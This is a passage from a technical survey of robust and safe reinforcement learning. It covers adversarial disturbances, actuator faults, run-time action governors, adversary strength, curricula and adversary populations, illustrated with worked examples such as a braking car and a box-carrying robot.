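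- *TCRL* (2026) trains a critic for the worst-case cost of a constrained agent. Its adversary corrupts observations, so it can only cause actions that the policy would choose for some similar observation.

Liu and colleagues show for corrupted observations that, if the agent's policy is fixed, finding the attack with the highest cost is an ordinary decision problem with the cost as its reward. The same argument applies to corrupted actions. It is harder to train an agent that stays within its cost budget against this attack and still earns a good return against the other adversary.

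### Joints that fail for good

Unlike these perturbations, an actuator fault persists. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Yang et al., 2020) trained robots to handle joints stuck at a random angle. The policy receives a list of which joints work, so it can learn a different technique for each fault. Training without this list never produced a successful policy.

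After each batch of training episodes, the program looks for a combination of failures that the current policy handles badly and trains on it next. It first tests the failure of each joint alone and picks the one that lowers performance most. Keeping that joint broken, it then tests a second failure in each of the others. For a hand with nine joints and up to two failures, this takes about 18 tests instead of 45. The search can miss the worst pair. If two joints can replace each other, losing either one does little harm, so the search may never try losing both. Yang and colleagues accept this because they need only a difficult case, not the worst one.

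A policy trained with joint faults and an ordinary policy were compared on a three-fingered robot hand that had to turn a valve by 180 degrees. Both were trained only in simulation. On the real hand, the ordinary policy failed even when all joints worked, while the fault-trained policy succeeded with any single joint broken and with most pairs of joints broken. When random noise disturbed the commands, the fault-trained policy succeeded in 23 of 30 attempts, compared with 3 of 30 for the ordinary policy. The fault-trained policy also did better on a four-legged robot, tested only in simulation, but that task was harder because a walking robot can't simply stop using a broken leg.

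The ordinary policy had not been trained with any faults and had no information about which joints were broken. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing difficult faults rather than from training with faults at all. Yang and colleagues also assume that the robot correctly diagnoses its own faults, and they exclude cases where a joint is stuck at an angle that makes the task impossible.

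Diagnosing faults can help a good deal. If the car knows the state of its brakes, it can be going 2.53 m/s at 0.8 m from the wall when they work and 1.79 m/s when they are at half strength. Without this knowledge, it always has to be going 1.79 m/s or less at that point. Diagnosis doesn't help if the brakes fail after the car reaches that point.

### Failure at the worst moment

Mguni (2019), in *Cutting Your Losses*, lets the adversary choose when the fault happens. Up to that moment the agent earns its normal reward, and afterwards it can use only some of its actuators. Let V_partial(s) be the highest return that the damaged robot can earn from state s. If the fault can happen in any state, the value of the game satisfies

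V(s) = min{ V_partial(s), max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ E V(s′) ] }.

In each state, the adversary either triggers the fault or waits, which control theorists call a stopping game. The equation resembles the one for the safety value, with V_partial in place of the safety margin h. Mguni proves that the game has a value, so the order in which the players commit does not matter, and gives an algorithm that learns from simulated experience without a model of the dynamics.

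If the fault only takes away options, the value of the game is V_partial(s), the most that the damaged robot can earn from state s. The intact robot can guarantee this much, no matter when the fault occurs, by restricting itself from the start to the actions that the damaged robot would have. The adversary can hold it to this much by triggering the fault at once. The timing affects the value only if the fault causes a loss that the intact robot could not cause itself, such as a repair bill that is higher in some states. Mguni's general version includes such a penalty.

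The same argument applies to a cost budget. Because the fault may come at the first step, no policy can guarantee a budget that the damaged robot cannot meet. If the limit applies at every step, the intact robot must always stay in states from which the damaged one could remain safe. The car must therefore be slow enough for half-strength brakes throughout its approach, even while its brakes work at full strength.

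### Correcting the action at run time

Adversarial training tries to produce a policy that chooses safe actions. A robust action governor instead corrects the policy's actions while the robot is running. It is a kind of safety filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Robust Action Governor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), the governor works with a linear model of the system and a bounded disturbance w. At each step it solves

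minimize the distance between u and the policy's action, subject to: the next state is in the safe set for every allowed w.

If the policy's action already satisfies the condition, the governor leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it picks the closest action that does.

A program computes the safe set in advance. It starts with the forbidden states and adds every state from which, whatever the action, some disturbance leads into them. It then repeats this with the enlarged set. The states that remain outside this set after infinitely many rounds form the robust invariant set. In practice the program stops after a finite number of rounds, which can leave unsafe states in the safe set because further rounds can only remove states from it.

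The 2021 application is adaptive cruise control, where a car follows another at a target gap of 1.5 seconds. The follower can brake or accelerate by up to 3 m/s², and the governor treats the leader's acceleration, at most 1.5 m/s² either way, as the disturbance. A follower closing in at 3 m/s needs about 1.5 m to match the leader's speed if the leader holds it constant, but 3 m if the leader brakes at 1.5 m/s².

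The governor also runs during training, so the agent can explore without breaking the limit as long as the model is correct. However, the learning rule credits the policy's original action with the corrected action's reward, so the policy does not learn to avoid unsafe actions and should not run without the governor.

Weak brakes don't fit the 2021 model well. The designer could represent them as a disturbance that cancels up to 2 m/s² of braking, but the governor would also guard against a push of that size when the car isn't braking. *Robust Action Governor for Uncertain Piecewise Affine Systems with Non-convex Constraints* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) allows the effect of the action itself to be uncertain, which accounts for ageing and damage. It treats the system as a mixture of a few known models, and the governor covers every mixture by checking only those models. For the brakes, they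 would be one model at full strength and one at half strength.

Suppose the car is 0.85 m from the wall, moving at 1.8 m/s, and its policy does not brake. With half-strength brakes, a speed v is safe at a distance g if v² ≤ 4g. After 0.1 seconds without braking, the distance would be 0.67 m and v² would be 3.24, above the limit of 2.68. The governor therefore replaces the command with the gentlest safe braking command, about 3.1 m/s². If the governor were set for full-strength brakes, the limit would be 5.36 and it would not intervene.

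A guarantee for every step is impossible when the adversary acts at random times, as in the probabilistic game. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires only that the probability of staying safe be at least 1 − p against every adversary, including those that base their choices on the whole history. With p = 0.05, this would allow the car with the randomly released brakes to arrive at 1.85 m/s but not at 2.53 m/s. The paper constructs its shields for robust decision processes with finitely many states.

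These run-time methods guarantee more than adversarial training does, but only for systems simple enough to analyse. The governors need a linear or piecewise-linear model and must solve an optimization problem at every step. The cruise-control model has three state variables, far fewer than a walking robot.

A governor designed for half-strength brakes lets the car arrive at 1.79 m/s. If the brakes have only 40 percent of their strength, the car hits the wall at 0.8 m/s.

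## How strong should the adversary be?

A governor designed for 40 percent braking strength would have prevented that crash, but it would hold the car to 1.6 m/s on every approach, even when the brakes worked properly. The designer faces the same tradeoff when setting the adversary's strength in adversarial training.

In the speed example, a speed x has a cost of x + d, and the budget is 8. If the adversary can pick any d between 0 and a bound D, the best robust speed is 8 − D. Training with D = 0.5 helps little, because the agent learns to drive at 7.5 and still has a cost of 9.5 on the wet road, where d = 2. With D = 7, the agent drives at a speed of 1 on every road. With D = 8, it meets the budget only by standing still, so it makes no progress. If D is above 8, no speed meets the budget.

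### When no policy meets the budget

Suppose D is 9. Standing still costs 9, one unit over the limit, so the Lagrange multiplier λ rises at every update even though the agent can't do any better. In the exact min-max-max problem, every policy has infinite loss, so the loss can't rank policies. Training still produces a policy because λ is finite at each update, and as λ grows, that policy approaches the lowest possible worst-case cost.

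λ also stays large for a while after the cause of its growth is removed. If the multiplier's step size is 0.1, λ climbs from 1 to 50 in 490 updates. If the designer then lowers D to 2, the agent's cost is 6 below the budget and λ falls by 0.6 per update, so the agent stands still for another 82 updates before it starts moving. Control engineers call this windup. A cap on λ shortens the delay, but a cap below 1 would let this agent drive at full speed even when the budget can be met.

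The alternatives to the multiplier work better when the budget is out of reach. With a rectified penalty of λ = 10, standing still scores −10 and every higher speed scores less, so the agent again stands still, but nothing grows without limit. The search over target returns fails at every target, so the designer learns that the budget can't be met. With a multiplier, a λ that keeps rising after the measured cost has stopped falling suggests the same problem, though an agent that is learning slowly produces the same pattern for a while.

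A designer can sometimes rule out a task before training. *Robustness guaranteed reinforcement learning under uncertainties* derives a necessary condition for a safe policy to exist, which compares the limits of the actuators with the size of the uncertainty. For the braking car, no state is safe if the push is stronger than the brakes. The condition is not sufficient, so a task can meet it and still have no safe policy.

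### How a strong adversary spoils the data

The bound on the adversary can be too high even when the agent could still comfortably meet its budget, because the agent learns only from what happens in training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) give the example of a double pendulum, two poles hinged end to end on a moving cart. Learning to knock it over is much easier than learning to balance it. If the adversary masters its task first, nearly every attempt ends in a fall, and the agent gets few examples of balancing to learn from.

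Zhai and colleagues trained agents against adversaries whose force limit ranged from 1.3 to 5.8, then tested them on robots with altered masses. With Pinto and colleagues' method, robustness collapsed on both the single and the double pendulum once the limit passed a certain level. The half-cheetah is hard to topple, and the limit made no significant difference there. The hopper's results fluctuated. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a forward push endangers the hopper more than a backward one, so a higher limit doesn't always produce a more dangerous adversary. A force limit that suits one robot is therefore a poor guide to the right limit for another.

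Limiting the size of a perturbation also doesn't restrict how it changes over time. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) reports that learned attackers on four-legged robots tend to jump between the extremes of their range, whereas real pushes change more smoothly. The paper penalizes the weights of the attacker's network to limit how much its output can change when the robot's state changes slightly.

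### Raising the difficulty during training

The designer can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it as the agent improves, instead of fixing its strength in advance. *Curriculum-Based Adversarial Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Quad-Copter Landing* (Nguyen, Kotala and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated ship-mounted robot arm that catches a drone in flight. The adversary controls the wind, and training has four stages, from calm air to strong wind. In the last stage, the wind also raises waves that move the deck and the arm's base.

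The program tracks a running average of the success rate, advancing a stage when the average exceeds 60 percent and going back a stage when it drops below 30 percent. The average falls faster than it rises. Starting from 60 percent, seven batches of complete failure bring it below 30, but it takes 29 perfect batches to bring it back to 60. The agent therefore has to keep succeeding for a long time before conditions get harder, while conditions that are too hard ease quickly.

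Within a stage, a second rule keeps the adversary winning about 30 percent of the time. If it wins less than 20 percent of the time, the random turbulence grows by 5 percent, and if it wins more than 40 percent, the turbulence shrinks by 5 percent. This rule adjusts only the turbulence added to the adversary's wind, and a separate limit caps the total wind speed.

Nguyen and colleagues compared this with random wind that grew from stage to stage. Both methods had similar success rates, up to 97.5 percent, within the training range of sea states 5 and below. In the rougher, unseen sea states 7, 8 and 10, the adversarially trained policy had a median success rate up to 16 percent higher and a crash rate up to 14 percent lower. It ran out of time slightly more often, by less than 3 percent, because it was more cautious. The random wind was not adapted to the agent, so part of the gain may come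 from the schedule rather than the adversary.

Schedules can also control the strength of random disturbances. In *Stability-aware Residual Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robotic Manipulator Disturbance Compensation* (2026), a policy corrects for the payloads, friction and impacts that a robot arm's conventional controller fails to cancel. The disturbance ranges widen when the policy corrects enough of what the controller leaves, and go back a step when it corrects too little.

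Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto compared schedules for perturbing the motor commands of simulated walking robots in *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025). They first trained a policy on recorded data, then continued training while perturbing its commands with some probability. Raising this probability at a steady rate worsened the policy's performance without perturbations, and a schedule that adjusted the probability based on the policy's measured performance reduced this loss. They computed the perturbations only once, against the first policy, so these may no longer have been the worst ones for the final policy.

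*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) varies the adversary's skill instead of its force. The adversary earns a bonus for acting randomly, weighted by a number called the temperature. Suppose a push from the left lowers the agent's return by 10 more than a push from the right. At a temperature of 100, the adversary pushes from the left 52 percent of the time. At 10 it does so 73 percent of the time, and at 1 nearly 100 percent. Training starts at a very high temperature, where the adversary acts almost randomly, and ends near zero, where it is fully competent.

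None of these schedules involves a cost budget. For a constrained agent, the designer could raise D whenever the measured cost under attack is within budget, but would also have to set a minimum return. In the speed example, the budget rule alone would keep raising D until it reached 8, when the agent stands still. If the minimum return is 5, the schedule stops at D = 3.

### Charging the adversary for its pushes

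H-infinity control, a branch of control theory, limits the effect of a disturbance instead of its size. It looks for a controller under which the total output, for example the deviation from a target, never exceeds a fixed multiple of the total disturbance. This multiple limits the gain of the system. Han, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *H∞ Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Robust Stability Guarantee*, turned the idea into a reward for a learned adversary, which maximizes the average of

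c(s) − η² ‖d‖.

Here c(s) is a control cost, such as a pole's deviation from upright, ‖d‖ is the size of the disturbance, and η² sets how heavily the adversary is penalized for it. The adversary gains from a push only if the push does enough damage for its size.

Penalizing the adversary's disturbance instead of bounding it is harder when the agent has a cost budget. Suppose the adversary in the speed example has no hard limit but incurs a penalty of 0.25d² for a disturbance of d. It then maximizes λd − 0.25d², so it chooses d = 2λ. Every violation raises λ, which strengthens the adversary and makes the violation worse. A fixed bound doesn't create this feedback.

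The feedback disappears if the price is part of the constraint, so that λ multiplies both:

cost ≤ budget + 0.25d², for every d.

In the speed example, this means x + d ≤ 8 + 0.25d². The strictest case is d = 2, which limits the speed to 7. At that speed, the agent's cost on the wet road is 9, one unit over the original budget. Unlike a hard bound, this constraint covers disturbances of every size, but it allows a larger excess when the disturbance is larger. None of the experiments below tests this kind of budget.

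### The dissipation constraint

Zhai and colleagues require both players to respect a limit on the gain. They write the signal to be limited as the reward r, and the constraint, with κ² for the limit, is

E[F(s′)] − F(s) ≤ ½ (κ² ‖d‖ − ‖r‖).

F is a nonnegative function that acts like stored energy. The inequality limits each step's rise in stored energy to what the disturbance supplies minus what leaves as output. Summing the inequality over a run cancels every value of F except the first and last. If F starts at zero, the total of ‖r‖ is at most κ² times the total of ‖d‖, which bounds the gain.

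A neural network learns F. The agent maximizes its usual objective minus μΔ, where Δ is the amount by which a step violates the inequality and μ is the weight of the constraint. The adversary maximizes the opposite of that usual objective, also minus μΔ, so it loses reward for pushes that destabilize the robot out of proportion to their size, but not for large pushes as such. Han and colleagues' adversary instead earns reward by causing as much damage as possible per unit of push.

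The theory fits tasks in which the signal is an error that should go to zero. A running robot earns a high reward even without a disturbance, so its total reward cannot stay within κ² times zero. Zhai and colleagues also train F to match an estimate of how much better an action is than average. That estimate is often negative, but the theorem requires F to be zero or positive. In practice, the constraint is better understood as a way to restrain training than as a stability guarantee.

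In their main test, they trained the robot with normal masses and then multiplied the masses of two body parts by factors from 0.1 to 1.9, giving 100 combinations. For each method, the table shows the percentage of combinations in which the robot failed in fewer than 2 percent of episodes, based on seven training runs.

| Training method | Pendulum | Double pendulum | Half-cheetah | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
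| No disturbance | 59 | 36 | 67 | 15 |
| Force adversary of Pinto and colleagues | 73 | 41 | 83 | 20 |
| Noisy action adversary of Tessler and colleagues | 71 | 27 | 47 | 13 |
| Domain randomization over the tested masses | 78 | 33 | 84 | 22 |
| Force adversary with dissipation constraint | 77 | 44 | 87 | 38 |

The constrained pair did best on three robots and almost tied for first on the pendulum. It never trained on altered masses, whereas domain randomization trained on the same range of masses used in the test. The hopper was still unreliable in over 60 percent of the combinations. The constraint also let the pendulum agents benefit from stronger adversaries at force limits where the unconstrained method had collapsed.

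On a real quadcopter, the policy followed pitch and roll commands more accurately than a conventional controller, and yaw commands slightly less accurately. It also flew through gates while carrying loads of up to 99 grams. Zhai and colleagues did not fly the other learned policies, so the flights don't show what the constraint contributed.

### A ratio of cost to disturbance

A price or a gain limit is one more number for the designer to tune. In *Taming the Adversary*, Taeho Lee and Donghwan Lee avoid it by dividing. If C is the discounted total control cost and W the discounted total of ‖d‖², the two players solve

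min over π, max over ν, of C(π, ν) / W(ν).

In this method, "cost" is the quantity the controller is meant to minimize, such as the squared angle of a pole, so it acts as a negative reward. The method has no separate safety cost and no budget b. The same is true of Han and colleagues' method, while Zhai and colleagues' constraint concerns stability.

The program uses the logarithm of the ratio, ln C − ln W. The agent follows the gradient ∇C/C, which points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient ∇C, and the adversary follows ∇C/C − ∇W/W. Doubling every push quadruples W, so the adversary gains only if the control cost more than quadruples. Using the ratio therefore changes what the adversary learns but not the agent's goal.

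The ratio has a flaw when the undisturbed cost isn't zero. Suppose that cost is 1 and every unit of W adds 2. The ratio is then 2 + 1/W, which is 3 at W = 1 and 12 at W = 0.1, so the adversary does best by barely pushing. H-infinity control avoids this by counting only the output that the disturbance causes. Lee and Lee leave proving a limit on the gain to future work.

The experiments used a single and a double pendulum, with 20 training runs per method. During training, the adversary could push the single pendulum with a force of up to 2.5 and the double pendulum with up to 5. The tests either applied a constant sideways force of up to 6 or changed the masses with no force. The table shows the control cost on the single pendulum, where lower is better. The worst masses come from a grid that varied the pole's mass from a quarter to four times normal and the cart's from half to twice normal.

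| Training method | No disturbance | Force of 6 | Worst masses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No disturbance | 0.61 | 28.8 | 19.4 |
| Random masses | 0.78 | 53.6 | 11.8 |
| Random force | 1.45 | 41.0 | 39.2 |
| Force adversary, no ratio | 0.59 | 28.5 | 21.9 |
| Action adversary, probabilistic | 4.24 | 43.3 | 20.3 |
| Action adversary, noisy | 8.17 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| Force adversary, ratio | 1.91 | 34.1 | 16.7 |

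The ratio did not clearly help here. Without disturbances, training with it led to three times the cost of ordinary training, and under the largest force it did worse than both ordinary training and the force adversary without a ratio.

The double pendulum is much harder to balance, and an episode ends if it falls. Without disturbance, the ratio method had a cost of 0.08, about 30 times lower than ordinary training. Under a force of 4, within the training range, the pendulum fell in 8 percent of episodes with the ratio method and in 54 to 100 percent with the five main comparison methods. Most of this advantage disappeared under a force of 6, beyond the training range, where the pendulum fell in 78 percent of episodes with the ratio method and in 87 to 100 percent with the others.

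When the masses changed, the ratio method had the lowest cost in eight of nine combinations. In the ninth, a heavy upper pole on a light lower one, it was among the worst. Averaged over all nine, it was not reliably better than training with a random force. Lee and Lee conclude that regulating the adversary helps most when an unregulated one would do the most damage, which agrees with the collapse Zhai and colleagues saw on the pendulums.

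### An adversary that learns faster

These methods all restrain the adversary. *MAGICS* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead makes it learn faster than the agent and changes how the critic learns. The goal is for training to settle rather than circle as the gradient steps did in the speed example.

A small game shows why speed can help. The agent chooses x to maximize, and the adversary chooses d to minimize,

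½x² + 2xd + ½d².

The adversary's best response to any x is d = −2x, which leaves the agent with −1.5x², so the agent should choose x = 0. But if d stays fixed, the term ½x² rewards the agent for moving away from zero, so the adversary has to respond before the agent has moved far. If the adversary's step size is τ times the agent's and both are very small, x and d settle at zero when τ is above 1, circle around zero when τ is exactly 1, and spiral outwards when τ is below 1.

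In MAGICS, the critic also anticipates how both policies will respond. An ordinary critic reduces its prediction error as if the policies were fixed. If L is this error, ω the critic's parameters, θ the agent's and φ the adversary's, the MAGICS critic follows

∂L/∂ω + (dθ/dω) · ∂L/∂θ + (dφ/dω) · ∂L/∂φ.

The two added terms estimate how a change in the critic would shift the policies and how that shift would change the critic's error. Computing them makes each critic update take 5.5 times as much computation with the learning algorithm A2C and 10.5 times as much with soft actor-critic (SAC). An approximation reduces the SAC figure to 1.8.

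Wang and colleagues prove that training converges to a local equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player gains from a small change, allowing for the adversary's response to the agent. The proof requires that all three networks start close enough to such an equilibrium, that τ is above an unknown threshold and that the critic's steps become vanishingly small compared with the agent's. Usually the critic learns fastest. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover randomly initialized networks, and the equilibrium can be unsafe, with a negative safety value. The proof also doesn't include a Lagrange multiplier.

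The experiments compared the full method with two others that used an ordinary critic, one with the faster adversary and one with equal learning rates. The table shows how each agent did against the full method's adversary, measured by the agent's win rate for the pendulum and by reward for the half-cheetah.

| Training | Pendulum, A2C | Half-cheetah, A2C | Pendulum, SAC | Half-cheetah, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
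| Faster adversary and anticipating critic | 79% | 972 | 67% | 1444 |
| Faster adversary only | 36% | 316 | 52% | 1218 |
| Equal learning rates | 60% | 361 | 61% | 990 |

The full method had the best result in every column, and its safety version also withstood harder pulls than its predecessor on a real four-legged robot. But speeding up the adversary without changing the critic is unreliable. It did worse than equal learning rates on the pendulum with both algorithms, and on the half-cheetah it helped only with SAC.

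### What robustness costs when nothing goes wrong

In the speed example, an agent prepared for D = 2 earns 6 on a dry road instead of 8. Experiments without a disturbance have found both losses and gains from such preparation.

| Experiment | Undisturbed result after adversarial training |
|---|---|
| Pinto and colleagues, force adversary | higher average return on four of five robots |
| Tessler and colleagues, action adversary | higher return on most robots |
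| Nie and colleagues, test of the same action adversary | lower on all four robots, on the ant 705 instead of 5548 |
| Tan and colleagues, landing a spacecraft | unchanged with one attack, score down from 2.21 to 1.74 with another |
| Li and colleagues, every-step limit | return comparable to other constrained agents |
| Lee and Lee, single pendulum | control cost 1.91 instead of 0.61 |
| Lee and Lee, double pendulum | control cost about 30 times lower |
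| Nguyen and colleagues, catching a drone | success similar to training with random wind |

As with DRAC, a gain can't come from robustness itself. It means that ordinary training stopped short of the best policy and the disturbances helped the agent get closer to it. This fits Lee and Lee's results, since ordinary training handles the single pendulum well and the double pendulum badly. As ordinary training improves, such gains should shrink and the loss should become visible.

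Most of these experiments have no cost budget, so they don't show how much return a constrained agent gives up by holding part of its budget in reserve. The size of that reserve depends on D, and training against several values of D would show how much return the agent loses at each. The hopper's erratic results are a reason to repeat each run with several random starts.

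## Which disturbances do learned adversaries miss?

An adversary of the right strength still has to find the worst disturbance within its bounds. If ν̂ is the adversary that training produces, it is only one of the allowed adversaries, so

J_c(π, ν̂) ≤ max over ν of J_c(π, ν).

The constraint applies to the worst-case cost on the right-hand side, but the multiplier λ responds to the cost the adversary finds, on the left-hand side. A poor search therefore makes the agent look safer than it is.

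### Stopping at the wrong peak

Suppose a delivery robot carries a heavy box on its right side. The adversary pushes it sideways with a force d between −1 (hard to the left) and 1 (hard to the right). The cost is the number of seconds the robot spends off balance,

c(d) = 5 + 2d + 4d²,

and the budget is 8. A gentle push to the left offsets the weight of the box and lowers the cost slightly, but a hard one tips the robot the other way.

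| Push d | −1 | −0.5 | −0.25 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 7 | 5 | 4.75 | 5 | 11 |

A cost-maximizing adversary that learns by gradient steps follows the slope 2 + 8d. If it starts at d = −0.5, the slope is −2, so it moves left until it reaches −1. No small change raises the cost there, so the adversary has converged. The agent's cost is then 7, which is within budget. A second adversary that starts at d = 0 moves right and reaches a cost of 11.

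The multiplier then makes the violation worse. Because the measured cost is below the budget, λ falls and the agent uses up the slack. If working faster multiplies every cost by the same factor, the agent speeds up until the cost under the push to the left reaches 8, which raises the cost under the push to the right to 12.6.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the general reason learned adversaries miss some disturbances. The return is usually a highly non-convex function of the adversary's parameters, with many peaks and valleys, so gradient steps tend to end at a local optimum.

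### Learning to beat one opponent

Training against a strong adversary can also leave an agent vulnerable to other disturbances, because the agent adapts to that adversary's policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that walks east while an adversary controls a wind from the north or south. If the adversary's policy is fixed, the robot learns to lean against the wind it expects and can topple when the wind stops or changes direction.

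An adversary that draws random pushes from a bell curve around one value, as most continuous policies do, won't expose the robot to an episode of steady wind from an unpredictable side. A narrow curve amounts to a fixed push, and the pushes from a wide curve cancel out over time.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested whether agents could handle adversaries they had not trained against by swapping adversaries between training runs that started from different random parameters. Agents trained against a single adversary earned a high return against their own adversary and a very low one against adversaries from other runs. All these adversaries obeyed the same limits, so training had ended in a poor local optimum, although the training curves looked good. Agents trained against three adversaries did about as well after a swap as before.

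An agent can also overfit to the size of the disturbances it trains against. According to *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents trained against perturbations of one constant size were robust near that size but not against much smaller or larger ones. Choosing the size at random during training made them robust over a wider range.

### Disturbances the adversary can't produce

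An adversary's actions cannot reproduce some real disturbances. Vinitsky and colleagues let the adversary add up to 0.25 to each of the agent's motor commands, which ranged from −1 to 1. They note that such an adversary cannot represent large changes in mass or friction.

The adversary cannot imitate a delay either. If commands arrive one step late, the robot executes the previous command, which is equivalent to adding the difference between the previous and current commands to the current one. When the agent switches from 1 to −1, that difference is 2, eight times the adversary's limit of 0.25. The adversary can imitate the delay only if the agent changes its commands by at most 0.25 per step.

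Slipping feet cause a similar problem for an adversary that applies forces. Suppose a 50 kg robot stands on two feet, so each carries about 245 newtons. With a friction coefficient of 0.8, each foot can push sideways with up to 196 newtons before it slips. On ice with a coefficient of 0.1, the limit is about 25 newtons. To imitate the ice, the adversary may need to apply up to 171 newtons at each foot.

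In the probabilistic game, the adversary takes over each step with probability α, so it can't realistically produce a lasting fault. If α is 0.1, the chance that it controls 50 given steps in a row is 10⁻⁵⁰, so the agent will almost certainly never experience a motor failure that lasts a second or two.

### Little signal, or the wrong one

Suppose a robot falls only if it is pushed to the right twelve times in a row, and an untrained adversary chooses left or right at random. Each series of twelve pushes then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of causing a fall, and a batch of 1,000 series has a 78 percent chance of containing no falls. If the adversary's reward is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise, every attack in a batch without falls gets a reward of 0, and the gradient is zero.

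*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* measured how much the adversary's reward matters. Its adversaries attack simulated four-legged robots and lose a point for every step the robot stays up. They also earn small bonuses for tilting the robot, shaking it and pushing its joint torques past a limit, so they can learn from attacks that nearly succeed.

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations | Did the robot fall? |
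|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | yes |
| Without the bonuses for tilting and shaking | 650 | yes |
| Without the torque bonus | 720 | yes |
| Without the penalty for each step the robot stays up | 280 | no |
| Negative of the robot's own reward | 320 | no |

The last row shows the usual zero-sum adversary. It made the robot follow its speed commands badly and strain its joints, but never made it fall. According to the paper, a fallen robot earns zero, whereas a robot that keeps walking badly keeps collecting penalties, so this adversary is not rewarded for ending the episode. A reward-minimizing adversary missed a violation for the same reason in the earlier example of the muddy and the sloping route.

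A cost-maximizing adversary can learn little from a constrained agent's cost if that cost is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. A safety margin h helps because it shrinks as the agent approaches a violation, before it becomes negative.

### Training against several adversaries

If adversaries can get stuck depending on where they start, a designer can run several from different starting points. In the box example, 37.5 percent of starting points lead to the push to the left, which is the less harmful one. With independent random starts, the probability that every adversary misses the more harmful push is about 5 percent for three adversaries and 0.7 percent for five.

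Vinitsky and colleagues trained each agent against a population of adversaries. For every episode the program picks one adversary at random, and each adversary learns only from its own episodes. The adversaries get no explicit reward for variety, but they diverge because they start from different random initializations. The table shows the average return over ten training runs and eight tests that gave different body parts unusually high or low friction.

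| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1598 | 1565 | 1636 |
| Half-cheetah | 5592 | 5664 | 6046 | 6406 | 3656 |
| Ant | 2908 | 3206 | 3272 | 3203 | 3613 |

Training against a population of adversaries clearly helped the hopper, helped the half-cheetah somewhat, and made almost no difference to the ant. In milder tests that changed the mass and friction of the whole robot, the hopper scored slightly lower with one adversary (1094) than with none (1182). This contradicts the gains that Pinto and colleagues found with a single adversary in 2017. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the hand-picked points where Pinto's adversary could push.

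Domain randomization was best on two robots, but the tests used the extremes of the same mass and friction ranges it had trained on. It still did badly on the half-cheetah, because the agent learned to do well on slippery floors and neglected the others. With a different friction range, domain randomization became the most robust method there too.

On the hopper, robustness rose as adversaries were added, up to three, and then generally declined. Every population had the same total amount of training data, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that each adversary in the larger populations had too little to learn from, but they didn't confirm this.

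None of these agents had a cost budget, and picking adversaries at random is risky when there is one. If four of five adversaries push the robot with the box to the left and one pushes it to the right, the average cost is 7.8, which is within the budget of 8, but one adversary causes a cost of 11. So the budget has to hold against each adversary separately.

### Selecting the worst, and mixing opponents

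Dong and colleagues train a group of adversaries. In each round, they estimate the agent's return against every adversary, update the k adversaries against which the agent's return is lowest, and then train the agent on its average return against the worst k. Averaging is meant to keep one unrealistic opponent from making the agent overcautious. Dong and colleagues report more robust policies than the baselines on several simulated robots. EPOpt, an earlier method that Vinitsky and colleagues describe, applies the same idea to domain randomization by training only on the small share of parameter draws with the worst results.

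The theory behind using a group of adversaries is weaker than it looks. Dong and colleagues argue that about 1/ε sufficiently different adversaries are enough to estimate the worst case to within ε, but their printed theorem gives this number as a minimum, not a maximum. A second theorem, for randomly drawn adversaries, assumes that the chance of drawing one within ε of the worst shrinks only in proportion to ε. If an adversary has n parameters and the program draws them uniformly, the chance shrinks as εⁿ, which is too small to be useful for a neural network. In practice the adversaries learn, so the method doesn't depend on these theorems.

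Averaging over the worst k can also let a single disturbance exceed a hard budget, so a cost constraint needs k = 1. With one push to each side and k = 2, the robot with the box has an average cost of 9. It slows down until the average meets the budget of 8, but the push to the right still has a cost of 9.8.

Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) add opponents one at a time, each trained to exploit the other side's current strategy. *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (2023) applies this method to robust training.

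| Robot's policy | Reward, wind from the left | Reward, wind from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Brace left | 10 | 0 |
| Brace right | 0 | 10 |
| Walk slowly | 6 | 6 |

PSRO proceeds as follows:

1. The robot braces left, and the adversary blows from the left. The adversary's best response to this robot is a wind from the right, which joins its population.
2. The robot's best response to a wind from the right is to brace right, which joins the robot's population.
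3. With two policies on each side, the equilibrium is a coin toss for both players, and the robot earns 5 on average.
4. The robot's best response to a wind from a random side is to walk slowly, which earns 6. No wind lowers this, so the process stops.

A robot that trains only against wind from the left has no reason to walk slowly. In larger games, a learning algorithm has to approximate each best response, so a weak learner can end the process too early.

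Evidence from other two-player games supports the method. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an experiment that froze each finished policy and trained a new opponent against it until the opponent stopped improving. It reports that policies from PSRO and a similar population method called a league were generally harder to exploit than a policy trained alone.

Another way to escape a local optimum is to add random noise to each gradient step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) does this for both players and looks for an equilibrium between distributions over policies instead of two single policies. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) also adds this noise when training drones, because training can get stuck at a local equilibrium.

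If training produces a mixture of agent policies, some of them may exceed the budget every time they run, as with the courier robot that tossed a coin before each episode.

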